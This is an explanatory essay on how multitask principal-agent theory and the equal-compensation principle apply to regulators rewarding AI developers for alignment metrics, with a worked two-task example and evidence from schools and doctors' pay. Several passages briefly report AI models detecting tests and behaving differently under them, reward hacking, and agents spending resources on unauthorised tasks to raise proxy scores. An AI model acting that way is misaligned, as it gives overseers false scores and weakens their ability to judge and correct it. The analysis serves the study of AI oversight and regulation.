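# Balanced incentives across several alignment metrics and the equal-compensation principle

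## Scoring AI developers on alignment metrics

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, without harming anyone else. Alignment metrics are numbers used as proxies for success at that work, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses or the share of staged situations in which it lies to a tester. A regulator can score companies on these metrics and reward the ones that do well. The rewards affect how much safety work a company does, and also which safety work it does, because researchers and computers busy with one project are not available for another. The standard account of this side effect comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), which studies how to pay employees who have several duties. Its theory also applies, with some changes, to companies that develop AI.

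### The regulator and the developer

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants a result, and the agent does the work, bears its cost and knows things the principal cannot observe. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled regulation this way, with the regulator as principal and the regulated firm as agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) describes their model. The regulator observes the firm's final production cost but not how hard the managers worked to reduce it (hidden effort), and the managers know the firm's technology better than the regulator does (hidden information).

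An AI regulator wants models to cause few harmful failures and to be rarely misused after release, but it sees only scores. It does not see how many researchers the developer assigns to each problem, how much computing power they get or how senior staff spend their time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose letting auditors interview staff and see governance documents and records of computing use. This would give auditors a fuller but still incomplete picture, because it is easier to count the processors on a project than to judge whether the people on it are the company's best or just those who were available.

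An AI developer can, for example, train its model to resist misuse prompts, which are requests for help with something harmful such as a cyberattack. It can also test the model for deceptive behaviour and repair what it finds, or research why a model behaves as it does, perhaps by studying the model's inner workings. Resistance to misuse is easy to measure by the refusal rate. Measurements of deception are less reliable, because someone has to invent situations in which lying would benefit the model, and the model may recognise them as staged. The research may produce nothing countable for years. During that time it is unmeasured safety work, which is valuable work that does not change any metric available to the regulator.

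Effort means the staff time, computing power and attention that a developer gives to one kind of work. A metric is a measured result that depends on effort, on chance and sometimes on gaming. Leaving gaming aside for a moment, Holmström and Milgrom write a metric as

$$x_i = \mu_i(t) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t$ is the list of efforts, $\mu_i(t)$ is the score that those efforts produce on average, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, the variation that the developer's effort does not cause. An unlucky draw of test prompts is noise, and so are a grader's mistakes. In the simplest scheme the reward is a fixed part plus a sum over the metrics:

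$$\beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a weight, the reward a developer receives for one more point on that metric. The marginal reward for effort is this weight times the points that one more unit of effort adds, and a developer compares marginal rewards across metrics when it decides where to assign its next researcher. Noise matters because a risk-averse agent wants compensation for a reward that depends partly on luck. A large company may care less about such risk than a salaried employee does, but Holmström and Milgrom point out that their analysis does not require a risk-averse agent, since the problem can also arise when the principal cannot observe the benefit it is trying to buy.

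Diversion means moving effort from valuable work to work that earns a higher score. A developer that moves ten researchers from studying model internals to refusal training, because only refusals earn points, has diverted them. An honest attempt at valuable research that fails is not diversion. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) makes the same exception, but applies the term to an AI agent within a firm when the agent spends resources on an unauthorised task to raise a proxy score.

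### What the regulator can offer

The reward need not be money. It can be permission to release a model, which is pass or fail. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) combine this with a second reward in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator bars any model below a compliance threshold, then randomly pairs the models that pass and gives the better one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster path to release. Each extra point improves a developer's odds of winning the premium, so the expected reward can rise smoothly with the score. The scheme uses a single compliance score, so a regulator with several metrics has to weight and combine them, and the choice of weights then matters as much as the auction.

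A public ranking works much like that premium, at least where rivals have similar scores. A regulator may inspect less often as a company's scores rise, or move the company into a low-risk class once it reaches a cut-off. Procurement can also be gradual or pass-fail. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI developers they buy from, which is a pass-fail condition, whereas a purchasing office that gives marks for safety when it compares bids makes the reward gradual. Legal protection, such as a law that protects a developer from some liability if it submits to audits, is normally pass-fail too. Brundage and colleagues are wary of it because broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

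A fine is a negative reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits with fines raise safety investment without extra public funds, but they also lower the profit from adopting language models, which might slow adoption. The paper's model assumes perfect enforcement, a strong assumption for a regulator that has to rely on test scores.

Smooth and pass-or-fail rewards create different incentives in practice. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of the target, or has already reached it, has a reason to hold sales back for the next month. That reason disappears if pay rises by the same amount with every sale. A release threshold affects AI developers in a similar way. A developer that is certain to pass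 or certain to fail gains nothing from another point, so the reward motivates only those near the threshold. Noise in the scores softens this effect somewhat, because a developer just above the threshold will still try to raise its score as a margin against bad luck.

### How a score goes wrong

A metric can divert effort from other work without anyone being dishonest. Holmström and Milgrom open with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Those teachers would still be working hard to teach real skills, and the exam could measure those skills accurately. Holmström suspects the same pattern behind BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since the company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results while small delays in repairs and backup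 checks seemed to carry little risk. An AI developer that concentrates on improving its refusal rate is in a very similar position.

People can also raise a metric by faking it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. By Holmström's account, these accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, with staff correcting the pupils' answers. Holmström models this with two activities that raise the metric equally, $x = e_1 + e_2$, where the principal values only the real work, $e_1$. A higher weight on the metric leads to more of both, so the best weight is lower than the full value of the real work.

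The closest case to AI testing is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* warns that developers could build AI systems to do the same, and adds that a model can adapt to test conditions without being told to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer can therefore report a false score in good faith, so its intent is a poor guide to the score's accuracy.

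Some metrics were flawed before anyone tried to raise them. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, with general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the scores rise with ability and with the computing power spent on training. A company could raise such a score by building a bigger model, without doing any safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance and 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates. It also shows how a refusal rate can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Because hateful requests are more common in real conversations, the estimated exposure to hateful or toxic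 content is more than six times as high as the exposure to self-harm content.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into several mechanisms, including one in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise and another in which an agent with different goals manipulates the measure. Diversion fits the law only loosely. If the regulator treats the refusal rate as a stand-in for safety as a whole, diversion makes it a less reliable one, but the rate may still measure refusals perfectly. In Holmström's two-task example, the principal measures sales without error, yet strong pay for sales still draws time away from the firm's reputation. Better tests can fix a bad metric and inspection may catch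 manipulation, but neither stops a developer from neglecting the work that earns less.

### From AI systems to AI companies

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied multitask theory to AI, treating the AI system rather than its developer as the agent. It compared the system's reward function, the formula that scores each outcome, to an employment contract that cannot cover every case. For example, engineers can reward a self-driving car for arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but they have no good way to reward it for making room for other drivers. Holmström and Milgrom's result then suggests keeping the reward for arriving fast low, so that the unreliable reward for cooperative driving still affects how the car drives. Sometimes it is better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward function altogether.

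Wang and Huang (2026) prove a general version in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. A model divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality $i$, $r_i$ the evaluator's reward for it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, the degree to which evaluation drives the model's behaviour. The model then acts as if a covered quality were worth $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$ and an uncovered one only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. The uncovered qualities always get the lowest weight relative to their true value, and the model gives them less effort than it ideally would. Engineers can estimate the size of the distortion before release because the evaluator is software whose formula they can inspect.

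Nobody can inspect a company that way, and a company has its own aims before anyone regulates it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that an AI system's goal comes, in principle, from its designer, while human agents have goals of their own. Human agents also read unwritten terms into a contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a worker paid only for moving boxes will walk around it to avoid having to pay for the damage, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also count Google as an artificial agent. When its software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, the offence mattered to the company because of the ethics of its staff and shareholders and the reactions of users, investors and advertisers.

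Reasons like these are unpaid motives, meaning any reason to do a task other than the regulator's reward. Some are commercial. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers pressures that can make a company less careful, including competition, managers' interest in short-term profit and the possibility that the company could not pay for the harm it caused. Wang and Huang use a single $\lambda$, which applies the inner motive equally to everything of value. A company's motives are probably less even, because customers notice a chatbot that insults them but few would notice if the company cancelled a study of its internals.

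The regulator also has fewer tools than an employer. Holmström observes that firms use performance pay sparingly and instead steer people through job assignments and rules. A school, for example, can assign basic skills to one teacher and creative work to another. A regulator that only scores results does not assign the developer's staff, so it relies more on rewards to steer their work. But the developer can hire, so a reward for one task may bring in new people rather than pull existing staff off other tasks. How much effort is diverted depends on how strongly the tasks compete.

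Suppose refusal rates are rising and the regulator suspects that developers are neglecting other safety work to raise them. It could add metrics to reward more of the valuable work, change the weights on existing metrics, or limit what a developer can earn from any one metric. Under the equal-compensation principle, a developer works on two competing tasks only if each pays enough at the margin. Which of these three remedies can meet that condition, and what can any of them do for work that no test measures?

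## The equal-compensation principle and its derivation

The pay a task needs to offer depends on what the developer gives up to do it, including other work. Holmström and Milgrom formalize this by adding a cost of effort to the metrics and weights described above. Their model explains why a small difference in pay between tasks can shift a large amount of effort.

### What the developer maximises

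In the 1991 model, the developer chooses its efforts $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ once and bears a cost $C(t)$. The cost is strictly convex, which means roughly that each additional unit of effort adds more to the cost than the one before. For example, the first researchers a company assigns to safety may have had little other work, but eventually the company has to move people off a product. The efforts also produce a benefit $B(t)$ for the regulator, who may be unable to observe it. The noise in the metrics is normally distributed, and the developer has constant risk aversion $r$.

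With a linear reward, these assumptions give the developer's payoff a simple form:

$$\beta + \sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} r V$$

The first two terms are the average reward under the linear scheme described above, and $V$ is the variance of that reward. The last term is the amount the developer would give up to avoid risk and receive the average reward for certain. Economists call the whole expression the certainty equivalent because it is the guaranteed sum the developer would accept in place of the uncertain reward.

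Only the two middle terms change with effort. The developer gets $\beta$ whatever it does, and $V$ depends on the weights and the noise but not on $t$. The developer therefore compares only the average reward from its scores with the cost of its efforts. As a result, a noisy metric motivates as much effort as a precise one if effort moves both equally and they carry the same weight, though the noise makes the scheme more expensive.

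### From the payoff to the principle

Suppose the developer adds a small unit of effort to task $j$. The average score on metric $i$ rises by $\partial \mu_i / \partial t_j$ points, and each point earns $\alpha_i$. The same work may raise several metrics, so the marginal reward is a sum:

$$w_j = \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{\partial \mu_i}{\partial t_j}$$

The extra unit also costs something, and this marginal cost is $C_j = \partial C / \partial t_j$. If $w_j$ is larger than $C_j$, the developer gains by doing more of the task. If it is smaller, the developer gains by doing less, unless it already does none. At the developer's best choice, then,

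$$w_j = C_j \ \text{ if } t_j > 0, \qquad w_j \le C_j \ \text{ if } t_j = 0.$$

Holmström gives the equation in this general form in the appendix to his lecture. The 1991 paper mostly uses one metric per task and one point per unit of effort, so each weight equals a marginal cost. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) uses the same condition for an agent with many tasks, setting the list of rewards equal to the gradient of the cost function.

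For two tasks that the developer actually does, dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{C_1}{C_2}.$$

Under the equal-compensation principle, a developer does two competing tasks only if the ratio of their marginal rewards equals the ratio of their marginal costs. The tasks compete through the cost function $C$. They are substitutes if doing more of one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if doing more of one lowers the marginal cost of the other.

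Holmström and Milgrom spend most of their paper on perfect substitutes, where the cost depends only on total effort, $C(t_1 + t_2)$. One more hour then costs $C'(t_1 + t_2)$ on either task, so the developer does both tasks only if $w_1 = w_2$. For example, if task 1 pays 10 an hour and task 2 pays 9, the developer gains 1 for every hour it moves from task 2 to task 1, without working any harder, so it will move all of them. If an hour on task 2 used up 1.5 times as much of the developer's resources as an hour on task 1, task 2 would have to pay 15 an hour to match.

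Paul Milgrom and John Roberts named the principle in their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*. Boyer (2011), in *The Twelve Principles of Incentive Pay*, calls it "equal compensation intensity" and derives it from the same cost function. He adds the qualification that it applies when the principal cannot monitor how the agent divides its effort. A regulator that could see the division could require the one it wanted. Boyer also writes that the task with the lower return gets "too little" time or attention, but his equations imply that it gets none with perfect substitutes and a constant reward per hour.

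### A two-task example

Few kinds of safety work are perfect substitutes, so it helps to have a case where competition is strong but not total. Let task 1 be training a model to resist misuse prompts and task 2 be testing it for deception and repairing what turns up. The developer's cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + 0.8\,t_1 t_2.$$

The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. The last term makes the tasks compete, since each unit of one adds 0.8 to the marginal cost of the other. Setting marginal rewards equal to marginal costs gives

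$$w_1 = t_1 + 0.8\,t_2, \qquad w_2 = t_2 + 0.8\,t_1.$$

Multiplying the second equation by 0.8 and subtracting it from the first removes $t_2$ and leaves $w_1 - 0.8 w_2 = 0.36\, t_1$. The same steps work for the other task, so

$$t_1 = \frac{w_1 - 0.8\,w_2}{0.36}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{w_2 - 0.8\,w_1}{0.36}.$$

These formulas hold as long as neither effort is negative. If one would be negative, the developer drops that task and works on the other until its marginal cost equals its reward. The table compares the result with the case of perfect substitutes. Changing 0.8 to 1 in the cost function gives that case, because the cost is then half the square of total effort.

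| Marginal rewards (misuse training, deception testing) | Efforts in the two-task example | Efforts with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5.56 and 5.56 | any split of 10 |
| 10 and 9 | 7.78 and 2.78 | 10 and 0 |
| 10 and 8 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 10 and 7 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |

A 10% cut in the reward for deception testing halves the effort on it, and a 20% cut ends it. The developer stops testing because misuse training now takes 10 units of effort, which raises the marginal cost of the first unit of testing to 8, and the reward no longer exceeds that. The testing itself is no harder or less valuable than before. The developer does both tasks only while the ratio of the rewards stays between 0.8 and 1.25. With a weaker interaction of 0.5, the ratio could range from 0.5 to 2, and with perfect substitutes, only a single ratio works.

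The regulator can cause the same result without changing the reward for testing. If both rewards start at 10 and the reward for misuse training then rises to 12.5, effort on testing falls from 5.56 to zero.

Competition also makes each incentive look more effective than it is. Raising the reward for testing from 9 to 10 adds 2.78 units of testing, whereas it would add only 1 if the tasks did not compete. But misuse training falls by 2.22 units, so total effort rises by just 0.56. A regulator that looked only at the deception metric would see testing respond strongly to the reward and miss that four-fifths of the extra effort was diverted from misuse training.

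*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* uses Euler's theorem, a rule for functions that scale by a fixed power, to show how the agent's pay relates to the cost of its effort. In the example, this cost is quadratic, so the part of the reward that depends on scores is twice the cost of the effort. At rewards of 10 and 10, the developer earns about 111 for work that costs it about 56. The fixed part $\beta$ can recover some of this pay, for instance through a licence fee, without changing the developer's effort.

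Such sharp responses assume a developer that adjusts even for small gains. At rewards of 10 and 9, a developer that kept an even split of 5.56 each would end up with 50.0 after costs, and one that adjusted fully would end up with 51.4. The gain is less than 3%, so a company with settled teams might well not adjust. At rewards of 10 and 8, the gain is 12.5%, which gives the company more reason to adjust.

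Motives other than the regulator's reward also affect the balance. If the developer's own staff or customers make a unit of deception testing worth an extra 1 to the company, a reward of 9 has the same effect as a reward of 10 would without them. The total return to each task has to balance, and the regulator controls part of that return.

### What the principle does not imply

Equalising marginal rewards requires unequal weights when effort raises some metrics faster than others. Suppose one unit of effort adds 5 points to the refusal metric but only 1 point to the deception metric, because every small improvement in the latter requires inventing new test situations. If the regulator pays 2 per point on both, the marginal rewards are 10 and 2, and the developer in the example does no deception testing at all. To make both tasks pay 10 per unit of effort, the regulator has to set weights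 of 2 and 10. Anyone who read only the published weights would think the regulator favoured deception testing five to one, although these weights reward effort on both tasks equally. To set them, the regulator has to estimate how many points a unit of effort adds to each metric, which the developer already knows.

That estimate goes out of date as the developer's score improves. Holmström and Milgrom let scores rise more slowly as effort increases, which is realistic for a refusal rate already close to 100%. The marginal reward for misuse training then falls as the score rises, even though the weight is constant. This weakens the all-or-nothing result for perfect substitutes. A developer may start with the task that has the higher marginal reward and begin the other once further points on the first take so much effort that the two marginal rewards are equal. The developer's own choices then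 produce the equality that the principle requires, but the regulator has no assurance that this happens early enough to leave much effort for the neglected task.

Equal rewards also do not guarantee a balanced split. With perfect substitutes, they leave the developer indifferent. At rewards of 10 and 10, it earns the same from ten units of misuse training, ten of deception testing, or five of each. Holmström assumes that an indifferent agent will choose the split that is best for the principal. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, call this the canonical tie-breaking rule and defend it by noting that a slight change to the contract would make the agent strictly prefer the action the principal wants.

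That defence fails here. If the regulator raises either reward slightly, the developer moves all its effort to that task, so no small change in linear weights makes it strictly prefer five units of each. An employee paid equally for two duties may follow the manager's wishes, because they lose no pay by doing so. But a company that is indifferent under the regulator's reward is likely to have some commercial reason to favour one task, and even a slight reason is enough to decide its choice. The two-task example avoids this problem because equal rewards there produce one definite answer, 5.56 units of each.

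Equal rewards do not determine the amount of work either. Rewards of 5 and 5 are as balanced as 10 and 10 but produce half the effort, 2.78 on each task. If even the first unit of work has a substantial cost, equal rewards below that cost produce no effort.

The principle limits what the regulator can induce, because the developer responds to its own rewards and costs. It does not mean that tasks of equal value should earn equal pay, since the benefit $B$ does not appear in the derivation. The regulator still has to choose the best outcome within that limit. Holmström and Milgrom treat this choice as a separate problem, in which the principal picks weights and efforts to maximise the benefit minus the cost of effort and the charge for risk, subject to the agent's choice.

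The difference matters when the regulator values the tasks unequally. If it wants 3 units of misuse training and 7 of deception testing, it should set rewards of 8.6 and 9.4 respectively. These rewards differ by less than 10%, although the regulator wants more than twice as much deception testing as misuse training. If it instead reasoned from the ratio of the efforts it wanted and set rewards of 5 and 10, it would get no misuse training.

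Sometimes the developer should specialise. If a unit of misuse training were always worth 5 and a unit of deception testing always worth 10, putting everything into testing would give the largest benefit net of cost. The regulator has reason to want both tasks when each loses much of its value without the other. This is plausible for AI safety, since a model that refuses to help any criminal is still unsafe if it deceives its own operators. But it is an assumption about $B$, and a regulator should defend it for the particular tasks it wants to balance.

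### The case for a linear reward

The derivation assumes that every point earns the same amount and that the developer divides its effort once, without watching its scores and adjusting. Holmström and Milgrom admit that both assumptions look ad hoc, but argue that the two cancel out.

If the agent really chose only once, a linear reward would not be the best one. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, with normally distributed noise, a principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed sum and punishing harshly when the score falls below a very low cut-off. An extremely low score is strong evidence of slacking, so a hard-working agent would almost never be punished. In an earlier paper (1987), Holmström and Milgrom objected that the principal would need very precise knowledge of the agent's preferences, beliefs and technology. They warned that small errors in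 those assumptions can make the scheme perform badly, in a passage quoted in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018).

The 1987 paper therefore lets the agent see its results so far and adjust its effort continuously. In that setting, the best reward is a linear function of the final score, and the agent keeps its effort constant. As with the salesperson paid the same for every sale, earlier results give the agent no reason to change its effort. The simple model with one choice and a linear reward gives the same answer as this continuous model and is much easier to use.

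A separate defence of linear contracts, due to the economist Gabriel Carroll, assumes that the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent. Dütting and colleagues explain that a linear contract then gives the principal the best guaranteed result. But it can earn less than other contracts would. In their worked example, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. In the worst cases, the ratio between the two can be as large as the number of actions the agent can choose from.

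This second defence is weaker for an AI regulator than it seems, because in Carroll's result the agent receives a fixed share of the principal's own gain, as when a brand pays an influencer a percentage of sales. A regulator cannot give a developer a share of the harm prevented, because it does not observe how much was prevented. It rewards scores on metrics instead, and a developer may have ways to raise those scores without improving safety. Carroll's guarantee therefore does not carry over to a weighted sum of test scores, even though the sum is as simple as a linear contract.

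A nonlinear reward is best in one known case that resembles AI safety. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse specialization*, study tasks that compete for the agent's effort but make each other more valuable to the principal. The best scheme gives large rewards only for success on several tasks together, so that the agent comes to see them as complements. It is typically nonmonotone, meaning that a better result can sometimes earn less. As Ederer and colleagues point out, the model assumes that each task either succeeds or fails. The best scheme for continuous scores would be much harder to work out. Still, the finding is a reason to treat the linear reward as a convenient benchmark, since a regulator that needs both tasks done may do better with a reward that depends on success at both.

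The principle also holds for nonlinear rewards if the reward rises smoothly with the score. The weight then becomes the slope of the expected reward at the developer's current score, and the developer compares marginal rewards as before. Under a release threshold, that slope depends on how close the score is to the threshold, so the marginal reward can differ greatly between two metrics with identical rules. The equal-compensation condition may also fail to identify the developer's best choice, because a large increase in effort that clears the threshold can be better than any small adjustment.

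### A company in place of an employee

Holmström and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profits build up from persistent effort. They had piece rates and sales commissions in mind, and acknowledge that they stretch the model beyond that. Misuse training may fit well enough, since a developer can retrain a model and see a new score within that time. A four-year research project does not fit, because a regulator that scores once a year will record nothing for the first three. Boyer's principle of deferred compensation is that the reward should cover the same period as the effects of the effort. An AI regulator would therefore have to keep its scheme stable for longer than most tests stay useful.

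The 1987 result also assumes that the agent's attitude to risk does not change as it gains or loses money, and that effort has the same effect on scores at any time. Either assumption could fail for an AI company. A company short of cash may gamble on a quick release, and a new model can undo months of improvement on a test. The developer then has good reason to change how it allocates effort partway through the year, whatever the shape of the reward.

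The model treats a company, which is made up of many people, as a single agent. This simplification is reasonable if senior managers can move staff and computing power between projects and want the regulator's reward. Boyer offers some support for it by recommending that, when outsiders cannot separate the contributions of a group's members, they pay the group and let it divide the reward. The simplification works less well if a safety team has its own budget and mandate, or if managers' bonuses depend on product launches.

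There is evidence that organisations respond to a published linear score. Ederer and colleagues describe the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News*, which in 2013 gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to faculty resources. Law schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Each school is made up of many people, yet these schools acted much as the one-agent model predicts. The magazine paid them nothing directly, but the students and prestige that the ranking brought were enough to motivate them.

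Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the principal knows the agent's cost function, which is perhaps their least realistic assumption for a regulator. Ederer and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, one type of agent finds task 1 easier and another finds task 2 easier, and only the agent knows which type it is. They prove that no openly announced linear scheme can get both types to work on both tasks, even if the principal offers a menu of schemes and lets each agent choose.

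When the tasks are perfect substitutes, no single pair of rewards works for developers with different relative costs. A developer that finds deception testing twice as costly as misuse training needs twice the reward for it, while one with the opposite costs needs half. When the tasks compete less strongly, the rewards don't have to match costs exactly. In the two-task example, equal rewards lead a developer to do both tasks as long as a unit of deception testing costs it between 0.8 and 1.25 times what the example assumes. A regulator scoring several developers needs all their costs to fall within that range, which narrows as the tasks compete more strongly.

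## Which kinds of work compete for a developer's effort

The two-task example assumes that misuse training and deception testing compete strongly for a developer's effort. If they helped each other instead, rewarding one would bring more of both. There is little evidence on this from AI companies, so the best tests come from schools and medical practices, where economists have directly examined whether rewarding some tasks draws effort away from others.

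### Substitutes and complements in safety work

Safety tasks compete when they need the same scarce people or machines. Someone who can retrain a large model without damaging its other abilities can probably also design a good deception test, and few people can do either. A developer can hire more of them, but they need time to learn its systems. Computing power is also scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and adding that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, a training run against misuse takes chips that could have run deception tests. Release dates add to the competition because the developer has to test the finished model, repair it and test it again in the same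 few weeks.

But the tasks can also be complements, meaning that a tool built for one reduces the effort needed for the other. Software that holds thousands of conversations with a model and grades the answers works for both misuse prompts and staged deception. A method for reading a model's internal states might detect both an intention to deceive and the recognition of a harmful request.

Replacing 0.8 with −0.5 in the cost function shows how much this matters. Suppose the regulator pays 10 for misuse training and nothing for deception testing. The developer's conditions are then

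$$10 = t_1 - 0.5\,t_2, \qquad 0 = t_2 - 0.5\,t_1.$$

The second equation implies that the developer does half as much deception testing as misuse training. Substituting this into the first gives $0.75\,t_1 = 10$, so the developer does 13.3 units of misuse training and 6.7 of deception testing. With 0.8, the same rewards produce 10 and 0. The developer does the unpaid testing because it lowers the cost of the paid training, and stops when another unit would cost more than it saves. Holmström and Milgrom accordingly find that the best reward for a measured task is higher when an unmeasured task complements it, and lower when the two are substitutes.

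A finding that serves several tests improves several metrics at once rather than changing the cost function. For example, a repair that raises both the refusal rate and the honesty score earns the developer points on both. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, a study of doctors' pay, call this commonality in production. Their example is a computer system that reminds patients about appointments, which could raise the rates of several unrelated screening tests.

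Whether two tasks compete may depend on the length of time considered. In the month before a release, a developer has only its existing staff and tools, so more of one task means less of another. Over a year or two, a tool shared between the tasks can save more work than it took to build. A regulator that scores developers at each release is likely to mostly observe competition between tasks.

### Evidence from schools and medical practices

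Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, report an experiment that paid for mathematics but not for reading. They paired 50 low-performing primary schools in Houston, Texas, by past scores and randomly chose one school from each pair for payments during the 2010–11 school year. Fifth-graders in those schools earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in practice software, and their parents earned another $2. Parents and teachers also earned money for meeting to discuss the child's progress in mathematics. The other schools got the same software without the payments.

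Students in the paid schools mastered 1.087 standard deviations more objectives than those in the unpaid schools, a very large effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) On the state test, their mathematics scores were 0.081 standard deviations higher, but their reading scores were 0.077 lower, which almost cancelled the gain in mathematics.

Parents in the paid schools were also 12.2 percentage points more likely to ask more about mathematics than about reading. Students' self-reported enjoyment of learning hardly changed, which counts against the idea that reading suffered because the payments had reduced their interest in school.

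The 2017 revision of the paper covers 84 schools in two cities and reports that science and social studies scores also fell in Houston. In Washington, DC, students earned money for attendance, behaviour, homework and other things that help with every subject, and their scores rose in mathematics and reading. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the people involved treated school subjects as substitutes. Their model uses the same kind of cost function as the two-task example, with a positive interaction between the subjects.

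The average result combines very different effects on stronger and weaker students. Those who started in the top fifth in mathematics gained 0.228 standard deviations in that subject and lost nothing in reading. Those in the bottom fifth gained nothing in mathematics and lost 0.165 in reading. A year after the payments ended, the weaker students were 0.223 behind their counterparts in mathematics and 0.170 behind in reading. Fryer and colleagues think these students learned from the experiment that they were less able than they had believed, though the researchers cannot rule out simple discouragement. Similarly, a reward for one metric might do no harm at an AI company with plenty of safety staff but lead a smaller one to drop its other safety work.

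The results of the study of doctors' pay are less clear. In 2002 PacifiCare, a health insurer, began paying medical groups in California for reaching targets on five measures of care. An average-sized group could earn at most about $30,000 a year in bonuses. In 2003 PacifiCare and five other insurers, which together supplied about 60% of the groups' revenue, started a joint scheme with bonuses roughly ten times as large. Mullen and colleagues compared the Californian groups with groups in Oregon and Washington state that reported the same measures to PacifiCare but received no bonuses.

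The small scheme had no detectable effect on cervical or breast cancer screening. Under the large scheme, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6 in the second, relative to the comparison groups. This was the only one of the six measures in the original joint scheme that improved consistently. Appropriate asthma medication fell by 2 to 8 points, depending on the comparison, even though all six insurers paid for it. Preferred antibiotic use, for which only PacifiCare paid, fell by about 3 points.

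Mullen and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of diversion, although the pattern looks like it. Most of the money rewarded finding patients and scheduling their tests, and the measures that fell depended on doctors' time. But the comparison for asthma medication uses only seven medical groups outside California, and the fall is not statistically significant relative to them. Mullen and colleagues also cite a study of British family doctors in which rewarded and unrewarded measures improved by about the same amount.

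Mullen and colleagues found no help for unpaid work either. Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, fell by 2.5 to 5.3 points relative to the comparison groups while it was unpaid, even though it should have benefited from the same reminder systems as cervical screening. It began to recover once the insurers paid for it. Mullen and colleagues suggest that adding a test to a reminder system still costs a little, and that the groups had no financial reason to spend even that. This is discouraging for a regulator that hopes a shared testing tool will lead developers to do unpaid safety work too. In the example with −0.5, the developer does the unpaid task only because it makes the paid one easier, whereas a chlamydia reminder does nothing for cervical screening.

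One plausible reason the two studies differ is that a child has a fixed number of hours for homework, whereas a medical group can hire another nurse. An AI developer is somewhere in between. It can hire people and rent chips, but perhaps not before the next release.

### Capability work as a competitor

Safety tasks also compete with capability work, which makes models better at what customers pay for. The reward for capability work depends on customers, investors and rivals, not on the regulator. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

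Suppose one task in the example is capability work, the other is safety work of every kind, and the interaction is still 0.8. If the marginal reward is 12 for capability work and 10 for safety work, the developer does 11.1 units of capability work and 1.1 units of safety work. Without capability work, the same safety reward would produce 10 units of safety work. The developer stops doing safety work entirely when its reward falls to 0.8 times the capability reward. This happens if the safety reward is cut to 9.6, or if the market raises the capability reward to 12.5. A regulator that adjusts metrics only once a year cannot prevent a market change from having this effect.

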